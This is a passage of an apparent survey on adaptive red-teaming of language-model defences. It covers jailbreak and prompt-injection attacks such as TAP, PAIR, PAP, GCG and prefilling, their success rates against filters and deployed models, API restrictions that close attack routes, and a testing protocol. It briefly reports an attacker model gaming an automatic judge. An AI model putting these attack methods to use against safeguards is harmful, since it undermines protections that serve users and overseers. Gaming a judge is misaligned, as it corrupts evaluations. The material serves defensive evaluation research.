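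They also conclude that automated attacks are worth running but cannot certify a defence, since an attack may fail only because it is weak. For the same reason, they don't want designers to treat defeating these particular attacks as a new goal.

Based on the contest, they advise companies to give human testers full details of the defences, and academic researchers to spend time trying to break their own work and make it easy for others to try. Automated methods may be catching up with people on some of this work. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new attack algorithms that used the model's weights. The best of these reached an ASR of 100% on the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. *Claudini* argues that defences should, at a minimum, be tested with this kind of automated research.

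The fourth lesson is that automatic judges are unreliable, partly because an attacker can learn to exploit them. In one test, the attacking model could choose the phrase that the target had to repeat. It learned to raise its score by writing an arbitrary string many times, but this showed only that language models tend to copy repeated text. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

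### What the study cannot show

The results cannot be used to rank the defences, because the team mostly followed each original paper's own test. Circuit Breakers' 100% is for harmful requests, for example, while MetaSecAlign's 96% is for planted instructions. The team also left out a promising group of defences, such as CaMeL, that make the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted material. They skipped this group because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, although they add that such defences suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) sets out a protocol for testing this group and others that check an agent's actions. When it appeared, it was still unknown whether these defences would withstand a strong, optimised attack.

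The attackers had advantages that outsiders often lack. GCG used the model's weights, the reinforcement-learning attack used the probability of a target text as part of its score, and the search attack received the detectors' confidence scores. The tests deliberately put no limit on computing power. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a defence can fail, but the results are weaker evidence of how often it would fail against an attacker who receives only text from a commercial service.

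The evidence on jailbreaks in particular comes only from the re-tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are related problems, and the same attack loop works on both. But refusing a request for a weapon and ignoring an instruction in an email are different tasks, and a defence could be better at one than the other.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Nasr and colleagues partly accept that a defence can be worth having even if it can be broken, since they recommend detectors as a way to block unsophisticated attackers. But they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day.

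The reported query counts rose somewhat when defences were added. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, it rose from 58 with no defence to 110 with MELON. The true increases are larger because these medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed. Even so, a program can send a hundred queries quickly unless the provider suspends the account.

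In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that attacks took much more effort. Their defence uses trained classifiers to screen conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Throughout its development, human attackers competed to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight target questions. The researchers also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

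An earlier version of the system had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and a redesigned one had 2 in 226,000. The redesigned version's rate per query was about half as high, but with so few events, a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The redesigned version also took longer to jailbreak. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the earlier version, after an average of 27 hours by their own account, and one for the redesigned version, after 100 hours.

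Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for a version of the redesign that needed less compute, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may also have universal jailbreaks, even though more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced none. It flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance did not come from refusing everything.

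An attack can also reduce the model's ability. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks on the earlier classifiers to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The wide gap between the two attacks suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on current models. They estimated the cost of finding one that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the difference between models at more than a hundredfold. When experts chose 500 combinations, the number that worked on Grok 4.5 rose from 63 to 385.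 The test excluded all methods that adapt to the target's replies, so these cost estimates may be too high for a persistent attacker.

Making jailbreaks harder to find is therefore useful, but the benefit is limited for universal jailbreaks. Once an attacker has found one, anyone who receives a copy can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

### Newer defences and their adaptive tests

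Several papers from 2026 include an adaptive test by the defence's own designers. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents, and repeats its whole attack procedure against the finished guard. The guard reduced the attack success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks on whether the agent keeps to its specification. An average over all the attacks would have hidden how little the guard helped with the second kind. The attacker had only three rounds of refinement, so the 8.3% figure may be optimistic.

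Other designers try to put part of the protection out of the attacker's reach. In *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), the application labels every piece of text with its origin, and the model gives less weight to text from untrusted origins. An attacker cannot change these labels. GCG and a second attack, both with access to the weights and 2,000 steps of optimisation, did worse by more than a factor of ten. However, both were existing algorithms that were not designed for this defence.

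*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves a rule that untrusted text can never authorise an action, and none of the adaptive attackers broke it. The paper also measures a defence that it does not prove, which stopped 94% of fixed attacks and did modestly worse against adaptive ones. This test had 30 scenarios and a query budget of 10. In the AgentDojo tests, the search needed a median of 13 queries against Gemini with no defence, so a budget of 10 could easily miss attacks that work.

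An adaptive attacker can beat a weak defence within ten rounds. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that browse websites for a user and meet pop-ups written by an attacker. The attacker knew how each defence worked, had no access to its weights and could revise a page for up to 10 rounds. An attack counted only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defence raised an alarm. The average attack success rate was 91.87% over 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% over 11 set-ups for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attacker could read the defences' explanations or full responses, which a real website owner would not normally see.

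*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) re-tests a jailbreak defence that reads the model's internal states. Its adaptive attack still succeeded on some requests with every part of the defence switched on, and the researchers repeated the attack each time they recalibrated the defence. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) attributes such failures to attackers learning from every attempt while the defence stays fixed. It proposes a defence that updates its rules as attacks arrive. That could make a universal jailbreak stop working sooner, but attackers could also try to influence the updates, so this defence needs adaptive testing too.

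### Combining defences

If no single defence is enough, the obvious step is to use several. Suppose two filters each let through a given attack prompt with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability that both let it through is

p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If the bookshop's two filters each miss 20% of spoiler requests (an invented figure) and their failures are unrelated, 4% get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is 12%. Combining filters helps most when they fail on different prompts.

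In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared combinations of defences, starting from 19 attacks and 15 defences. They gave every attack in a family the same number of queries per request (from 5 to 80, depending on the family) and kept five attacks for the main tests. They dropped combinations that made the model's ordinary answers much worse. The reductions below are relative, so a fall in ASR from 80% to 8% would count as 90%.

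| Combination | Average reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a safety reminder, three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Two input filters, two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Two input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | none |

The reductions in attack success rate were measured on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Tests on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using different requests, found similar reductions of between 84.8% and 100%. The combined defences wrongly rejected between 1.2% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts.

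But Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. Their results also show how much less effective an attack can be when it isn't adapted to the target. They tested the method of Andriushchenko and colleagues as a set of transferable prompts, which succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-2. The original study ran a new search on each Llama-2 model and reached 100%, though it used different requests and a different judge. The reductions in the table are therefore good evidence about known attacks but weak evidence about an attacker who studies the combination.

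Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven layers of defence around Vicuna-7B and attacked the combination. The layers were two filters for unusual text, two classifiers that read the model's internal states, a guard model that judges prompts and answers, a cautionary system prompt and a vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt. The attack was a genetic search that recombined fluent sentences and took account of the defence it faced. They ran it three times on 100 requests.

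Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. The guard model alone cut this to 3.0%, and all seven layers together cut it to 2.3%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Five of the other six layers had no measurable effect by themselves. The researchers removed the guard to see whether combining the other six layers helped. The attack succeeded on 64.7% of requests against the best single layer and 57.3% against all six together. Separate tests of each layer had suggested that the combined rate would be 47.3%, so combining them helped less than half as much as those tests suggested.

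The guard model looked nearly perfect against the first adaptive attack, but that result depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with an attack that works like PAIR. It tried about 24 candidates per request instead of 720, and so did much worse than the first attack against most of the layers. Against the guard it did better than the first attack, with an ASR of 19%. It succeeded on only 22% of requests with no defence, so the guard stopped few of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

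Errors on harmless prompts also accumulate as layers are added. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, Vicuna alone failed to answer 8%, adding the guard model raised this to 26%, and using all seven layers raised it to 83%. Twenty-three of those prompts had passed every layer when the researchers tested the layers separately. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the seven-layer system answered two. Luo and Han's combinations reduced usefulness far less, probably because they had selected for it from the start.

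## Evidence from deployed models and their changing APIs

Besides using guard models and filters to inspect what an attacker sends, a company can withdraw the API features that an attack relies on. Anthropic withdrew several during 2026. One was prefilling, which in 2024 had helped attackers succeed on all 50 test requests to Claude 3 Opus. The others are less obviously connected to jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it made the latest change to stop other developers from copying its models.

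### Where logprobs and prefilling are available

Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities in the 2024 and 2025 experiments, and the company's 2026 model announcements do not mention adding them. The API rejects prefilled answers on Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and Anthropic warns that it can also reject them on Haiku 5.5, a small model from October.

For other companies, published attacks show only that a feature worked when the attack was run. In 2025 researchers could read logprobs from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Early that year Li, Hu and colleagues prefilled answers on Google's Gemini 2.0 models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. All these models have successors, and a company can drop a feature with any new release. A tester can check whether a current model supports either feature by sending one harmless request with a prefilled opening and another that asks for logprobs.

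DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 on their own hardware can read log-probabilities and prefill responses, whatever the company's API allows.

### Anthropic's changes in order

The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Each row gives the first generally available model with the restriction.

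| Date in 2026 | Model | What the API rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | a prefilled answer |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | any temperature or similar setting other than the default |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | an instruction to turn off the model's reasoning |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | an instruction that forces the model to use a tool |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | edited history before a block of reasoning, on new accounts |
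| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | the same edits, on all accounts |

Anthropic did not explain in the release note why it ended prefilling. A request that ends with a partly written answer now returns an error before the model processes it. The attack's success rate is therefore zero, but this does not show whether the model itself would resist the attack.

Anthropic introduced the restriction on prefilling with new models, and older ones stay available for a while. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still lists Haiku 4.5 among the current models. In October Anthropic warned developers that code that uses prefilling with Haiku 4.5 could break on its successor, which implies that Haiku 4.5 accepts prefilling. An attacker can probably still prefill a Claude model, though not a recent one.

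The April change affects temperature and two settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. It probably won't much hinder someone who resends a prompt many times, because the replies will still vary if the default settings leave some randomness.

Fable 5 users can't turn off the model's reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking. The API never returns the reasoning itself, only a summary on request. In their prefilling attacks, Struppek and colleagues got past GPT-OSS-120B's refusals by skipping its reasoning, which a Fable 5 user can't do. They also found harmful content in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning even when its answer was a refusal, but a Fable 5 user wouldn't see the reasoning itself.

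Later models differ in whether developers can turn thinking off. Opus 5, from July, lets them do so at all but the two highest levels of effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. Opus 5.5, from September, doesn't let them turn it off. Sonnet 5.5, released six days after Opus 5.5, lets them turn off thinking before the first step but not between tool calls.

A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator. Developers could previously require the model to call one instead of replying in text. Like a prefill, forced tool use ruled out an ordinary written refusal, but it didn't put words about the subject into the model's answer. Anthropic announced the end of forced tool use without giving a reason.

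Anthropic does explain the last change, in *Preserved thinking*. The API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the developer's software sends back with each new message so that the model can continue its reasoning. A user could edit the conversation before such a block to get the model to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Companies could then train their own models on that text without permission, a form of distillation. The API now checks whether anything before the block has changed and, by default, returns an error if it has.

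Anthropic started with accounts created on or after 31 August because it saw the most distillation-related abuse from them. Older accounts remain exempt on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but not on Fable 5.2.

The check protects the model's reasoning but does not prevent users from rewriting a conversation. A developer can choose to have the affected blocks dropped, and the edited request then goes through. The check therefore hinders an attacker who wants to invent an earlier exchange with the model less than someone who wants to copy its reasoning. OpenAI's 2024 change to logit bias, probably also meant to prevent copying, disabled two jailbreaks as a side effect. It is not known whether this check has disabled any.

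### What the changes cost legitimate users

An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends prefilling an opening brace to get data in JSON and a character's name to keep the model in role during a long story.

Anthropic now offers other ways to control format, which can replace a prefilled opening brace. With structured outputs, a developer specifies the form of the answer and the API enforces it. Strict tool use does the same for the information that a model passes to a tool. For a character in a story, Anthropic suggests replacing the prefill with an instruction in the system prompt, which the model may follow less reliably than words already in its answer.

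Software that relied on prefilling stopped working when its users moved to a newer model. In the forum post *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a user describes an application that handled ordinary chat but failed to create files. The error showed that the application had ended its request with a partly written answer. File creation worked when the user switched to Gemini.

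Losing the sampling settings affected people who wanted repeatable output. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer asks how to replace a temperature of zero and objects that the change took effect the same day, with no transition period. Researchers can no longer use that setting to repeat a test either, although it never guaranteed identical answers.

The check on edited history affects software that shortens long conversations by summarising the early messages. Anthropic considers this the most common reason developers will have to change their code, and has built a replacement that makes the summary on its own servers. Developers can also have the reasoning blocks dropped, but the model may then write many more tokens, which they pay for.

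### What the API returns for a blocked request

Fable 5 runs classifiers on each request and on the answer as the model writes it. When a classifier blocks a request, the API marks the response as a refusal and adds a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. These markings help honest developers, whose software can send the blocked request to another model or explain the problem to the user. A refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text.

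An attacker can use the same information, since it shows whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model. It is much coarser than a logprob, but the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* succeeded using only a safeguard's yes-or-no verdicts.

From 2 June, Anthropic also did not charge for blocked attempts if the refusal came before any output. On 24 September it resumed charging in three categories, including biology, where it had measured few false alarms. Early refusals in other categories remain free, but according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* they all count against the user's rate limit.

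In October, Anthropic also began to let businesses that resell access tell it which customer sent each request. Anthropic can then ban one attacker without cutting off the whole business.

### The red-team study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

In June 2026 Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested two of these deployed models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacker could read only the text of the replies, and neither model accepts prefilled answers. The results therefore show how far an attacker can get without log-probabilities or prefilling.

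Franco used four families of attack:

- TAP, with a tree of prompts three levels deep.
- PAIR, with up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel attempts.
- PAP, the persuasion attack by Zeng and colleagues, which here rewrites the request once and takes no account of the target's reply.
- h4rm3l, which applies six fixed disguises, including encodings, ciphers and role-play.

An open-weight model without safeguards served as the attacker. Another model scored the replies during the attack, and three judge models from different companies then reviewed every apparent success. Franco counted a reply as a jailbreak if at least two judges agreed that it was one.

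A revised version, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), adds Fable 5.1 and requires four of five judges to agree. The original required a majority of three, but its most permissive judge confirmed at least 99% of the attempts it saw, so a majority almost always needed only one of the other two. The table gives success rates from both versions.

| Attack | Opus 4.8, three judges | Opus 4.8, five judges | Fable 5, three judges | Fable 5, five judges | Fable 5.1, five judges |
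|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 11.51% | 8.52% | 6.10% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.98% | 7.66% | 4.30% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP | 3.67% | 3.00% | 0.54% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| h4rm3l | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR figures cover only 38 of the test set's 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so they are not directly comparable with the other results. Franco abandoned PAIR on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

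Franco concludes that adaptive, iterative attacks cause most of the remaining failures. By the five-judge count, TAP and PAIR produced 1,000 of the 1,315 jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 570 of the 620 on Fable 5. The conclusion fits Fable 5.1 less well, because PAP, which makes a single attempt without feedback, succeeded on 597 requests there, compared with 685 for TAP.

### How much of the gap comes from adaptation

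The attacks had different query budgets. The standard TAP algorithm, with three branches from each prompt and the best four prompts kept at each level, sends up to 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts per request. The h4rm3l rate counts each of the six disguises as a separate attempt, which makes it look lower than a rate per request. But even if all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 were on different requests, the six disguises together would have worked on only about 1% of requests.

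Extra attempts do not explain the whole difference. A little over half of TAP's successes on Fable 5 came at the first level of the tree, when the standard algorithm has sent at most three prompts. Those prompts therefore worked on roughly 2.6% of requests, while all six disguises worked on at most 0.2%.

These first successes, like TAP's early lead in He and colleagues' comparison, came before TAP had seen any replies from the target, so the replies can't explain them. Much of TAP's advantage over the fixed disguises must therefore come from having a language model rewrite each request. Franco's comparison of adaptive and static attacks is partly a comparison of prompts written for the particular request and old disguises that developers know well.

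### Empty responses

Many attempts returned no text, so they could not count as jailbreaks. Franco recalculated the success rates using only the attempts that received a reply.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew some text | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success among these | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP success among these | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under TAP, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 nearly disappears. Franco takes this to mean that Fable 5 does better against adaptive search mostly by declining to engage. The comparison is not fully controlled, because each model answered a different set of prompts. If the blocked prompts were the most dangerous ones, the prompts Fable 5 answered were easier to handle safely than those Opus 4.8 answered.

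Anthropic's classifiers may also have caused some of the empty responses. Franco reached the models through another company's gateway and says that the study does not model production safeguards such as output filters. But Fable 5's classifiers are part of Anthropic's API, so they would have screened any requests that the gateway passed to that API. The results for cybersecurity, one of the areas the classifiers cover, fit this explanation. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.6% of those to Fable 5, though better training could also have produced this difference.

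The unadjusted rate is more useful to a developer deciding whether the service is safe, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty response. The adjusted rate better indicates what would happen if the blocking failed.

The model that receives a blocked request also matters. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had Opus 4.8 answer queries on some sensitive topics instead, and developers who use the API can choose a similar fallback. Some of the most sensitive requests may then reach a model that resisted jailbreaks on cybersecurity topics less well in this study. Anthropic argues that a successful jailbreak of Opus 4.8 would do less damage because the model is less capable. The success rates can't confirm or refute that claim.

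### Whether Fable 5.1 was a step backwards

PAP's success rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1, and those prompts may have been more persuasive. If the increase were due entirely to Fable 5.1 itself, it would be a serious loss of robustness within three months.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates more evenly. TAP's rate rose much less than PAP's, from 5.02% to 8.75%, and fell from 10.2% to 5.5% on child-safety requests. This is reasonable evidence that the model itself changed, but the stronger attacker could still explain the results. PAP may depend more on the attacker's skill because it has only one chance to write a convincing prompt, whereas TAP can recover from a poor start. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but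 Franco has not done so.

Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate at every voting threshold, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many of the five judges must agree. TAP and PAP together succeeded on 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. If one judge's vote had been enough, the rates would have been 10.39% for Opus 4.8 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five had to agree, they would have been 1.37% and 4.11%.

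The overall rates also combine different kinds of harm. The test set includes requests involving legal advice and trademark imitation as well as malware and the sexual exploitation of children, and the largest subcategory has about twenty times as many requests as the smallest. Each model was also weakest in a different area. The highest rate for Opus 4.8 was 26.7%, on phishing and ransomware, compared with 45.6% for Fable 5.1, on psychological manipulation, and 21.7% for Fable 5, on misinformation. A company that uses a model to write marketing text would therefore want to look at different rows of the results than one that uses it to review code.

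No one has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale. Franco read a small random sample of replies from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had counted as harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal or a cautionary remark and then gave the requested content. A judge who read only the first lines would have missed that content. The study's count may leave out some jailbreaks, because the five judges reviewed only the replies that the first scorer had flagged.

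These results are compatible with the more reassuring ones of Timm and colleagues, who found no combination of known techniques that was broadly effective against Fable 5. Franco wrote new prompts for each request and counted any success on any request. A model can resist every universal jailbreak in a test and still fail on one request in twenty when an attacker works on each request separately.

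### Why no single change gets the credit

Franco's comparison cannot show whether withdrawing prefilling made Anthropic's models safer, because neither Opus 4.8 nor Fable 5 accepted it. A comparison with the 2024 results, when attackers could still prefill, would not isolate the effect either, because too much else changed. Between the two studies, Anthropic retrained its models several times and added classifiers, and the studies used different requests, judges and attacks.

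The same difficulty applies to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which Franco did test on the same requests. Fable 5 is a new model with compulsory reasoning and new safeguards, and any of these could explain why attacks on it succeeded less often. Forced tool use ended and the check on edited history was introduced later, with Fable 5.1. Neither TAP nor PAP depends on forced tool use or edited history, so these changes are unlikely to explain any of the results.

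Measuring the effect of one API feature would require attacking the same model weights behind the same classifiers, with the feature on and then off. Anthropic could run this test internally, but outsiders can run it only on open-weight models, and those results may not carry over to a commercial service.

Outsiders can't always repeat the older experiments either. In 2026 Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, all used in published tests of transfer, prefilling or text feedback. Researchers can apply for continued access to the last two, but requests from anyone else return an error.

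Even current results soon go out of date. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for a time after its launch, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July, after Franco's first tests. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 responded so differently to persuasion that neither model's attack success rate is a safe estimate for Fable 5.2.

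## How red-team tests are run and what they should report

Attack results go out of date with each release, so developers attack every new model before launch and summarise the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Government testers attack some of the same models. OpenAI and Anthropic now report results from both single-prompt tests and tests with attackers who adapt. The two kinds of test measure different things, so their results need careful reading.

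### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September. For the static test, OpenAI collected prompts that attacker models had written when told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. The table shows the share of attacks each model refused, so higher is better.

| Kind of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
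|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the prompts are a static attack on Astra but closer to an adaptive attack on the older models. The comparison therefore exaggerates the improvement. Some of the rise from 5.8% to 97.3% would probably appear with any new model whose weaknesses differed from its predecessors'.

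In the adaptive test, the attackers hold a conversation with the model and change their approach after each answer. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The pass rate is therefore

1 − ASR(n)

where ASR(n) is the success rate within n attempts. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training too, and Astra again did better than the earlier models. This is stronger evidence of progress than the static test, because the attackers could adjust to each model they faced.

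Both tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards around the commercial service. When OpenAI attacked the whole system, neither known cybersecurity jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. A search for new techniques then found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, which a tester who stopped after the first two stages would have missed. OpenAI then added mitigations.

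The people running these searches could read the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards enforce, which outsiders can't. In one part of the work, the target model's computation alone took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on A100-class chips.

Four outside firms also attacked Astra, through an interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock behaviour that the company's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the task. The result therefore doesn't rule out jailbreaks that badly weaken the model. OpenAI's account of these tests gives no hours or query counts, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give the firms' failure.

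### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn tests separately, and their results can differ. In September 2026 it found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Anthropic also tests agents against adaptive attackers, partly through a live bug bounty that pays people for successful attacks.

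The effect of extra attempts is clearest in older figures for Opus 4.6, which SuperAlign reproduces from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The attacker planted instructions for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Against an agent limited to coding tools, all 200 attempts failed, with or without the safeguards.

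Repeated attempts added less than the formula for independent attempts predicts, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. The two higher rates equal 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests the test had only 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards changed the outcome in three of them.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini with realistic prompt injections, because searching for weaknesses by hand is slow and the models change quickly. The attacks adapt to the model, and the company runs them against both old and new versions, which makes adaptive testing part of routine development. Google (2026) describes its wider testing as a mix of large-scale evaluations and red-teaming, applied to both products and models.

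### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts take to break a model. Its red team has jailbroken every system it tested, so success rates would not separate the models. Xander Davies, who leads the team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. This 42-fold increase is in line with the 40-fold difference in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to UKTN (2025), a British technology news site, these times are for finding a universal jailbreak.

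The protection against requests about biological misuse took 5 hours to break, while the protection against other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and Davies concludes that safety gains come from engineering work rather than from more intelligent models.

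The institute automates much of its attacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a model that at first declined a dangerous request but eventually complied after the team used its own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The team also got hacking advice from the then-newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. Having the developer supply the queries is a good way to divide the work, because a fixed set makes the result easy to check and the attackers can still choose their method. The institute also found dozens of vulnerabilities in joint tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI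 and Anthropic, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

### A test protocol

A report should first state the exact model, the date, the system prompt, the active filters and everything that a query returned, because these details change the results. For example, Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its claude.ai chat site, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. The report should also state what the attackers knew about the defence. Attacks on MELON, for instance, succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design.

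The tester then tries every API feature that returns scores or lets a user set part of the answer, including log-probabilities, logit bias, prefilling and forced tool use. In 2024, prefilling jailbroke Claude 3 Opus after every transferred attack had failed. If the API rejects a feature, the tester should record the attack that needs it as unavailable, not as a model refusal.

The tester should tune a separate template for each model on practice requests and exclude those requests from the final count. The best argument for tuning per model is that R2D2 looked robust until the researchers changed the template. It also helps to report the hours spent on tuning, so that readers can judge whether attacks failed because the model is resistant or because the test was rushed.

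Testers should try suffixes of several lengths, since the best length was 25 tokens in one experiment and 40 to 60 in another. If the service has a filter, they should keep it on during the search, because Chen and colleagues' suffixes got past a filter reliably only when the filter had been on during the search. Testers also have to check that a suffix's tokens stay the same when converted to text and back.

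Red-team reports should give success rates for several numbers of attempts, for instance 1, 10 and 100. VentureBeat, a technology news site, notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not show how prompt-injection success rates change with repeated attempts. For Astra, OpenAI gives rates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, based on 1,810 attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

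Reports should also state whether a success rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios. Digital Applied (2026) lists a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is a share of attempts, and all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would break 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts. If it is a share of scenarios, the attacker would break only 0.41% of them with the same number of attempts.

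At least two judges with different weaknesses should rate the replies, and a person should read a random sample of the successes and failures. In Franco's study, the ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depended on how many of the five judges had to agree. The report should also give the refusal rate on harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that the share of harmless requests answered fell from 99% to 95.3%.

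Human testers should also attack the system, using full details of its defences and the best prompts from the automated runs. In the 2025 contest, participants succeeded even on the scenarios where the automated search had failed. Human testers can also look for a universal jailbreak, which a test may miss if it optimises a new prompt for each request.

### A worked example

Suppose the bookshop wants to know how well its assistant keeps the endings of 200 novels secret. The API returns no log-probabilities but allows prefilling. The tester tunes a template on 20 other novels, then runs six tests. All numbers in this example are invented.

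| Test | ASR | What the figure supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, 1 attempt | 2% | These prompts rarely work first time | The assistant resists 98% of attackers |
| Fixed prompts, 100 attempts | 7% | Repetition adds 5 points | Persistent attackers stop at 7% |
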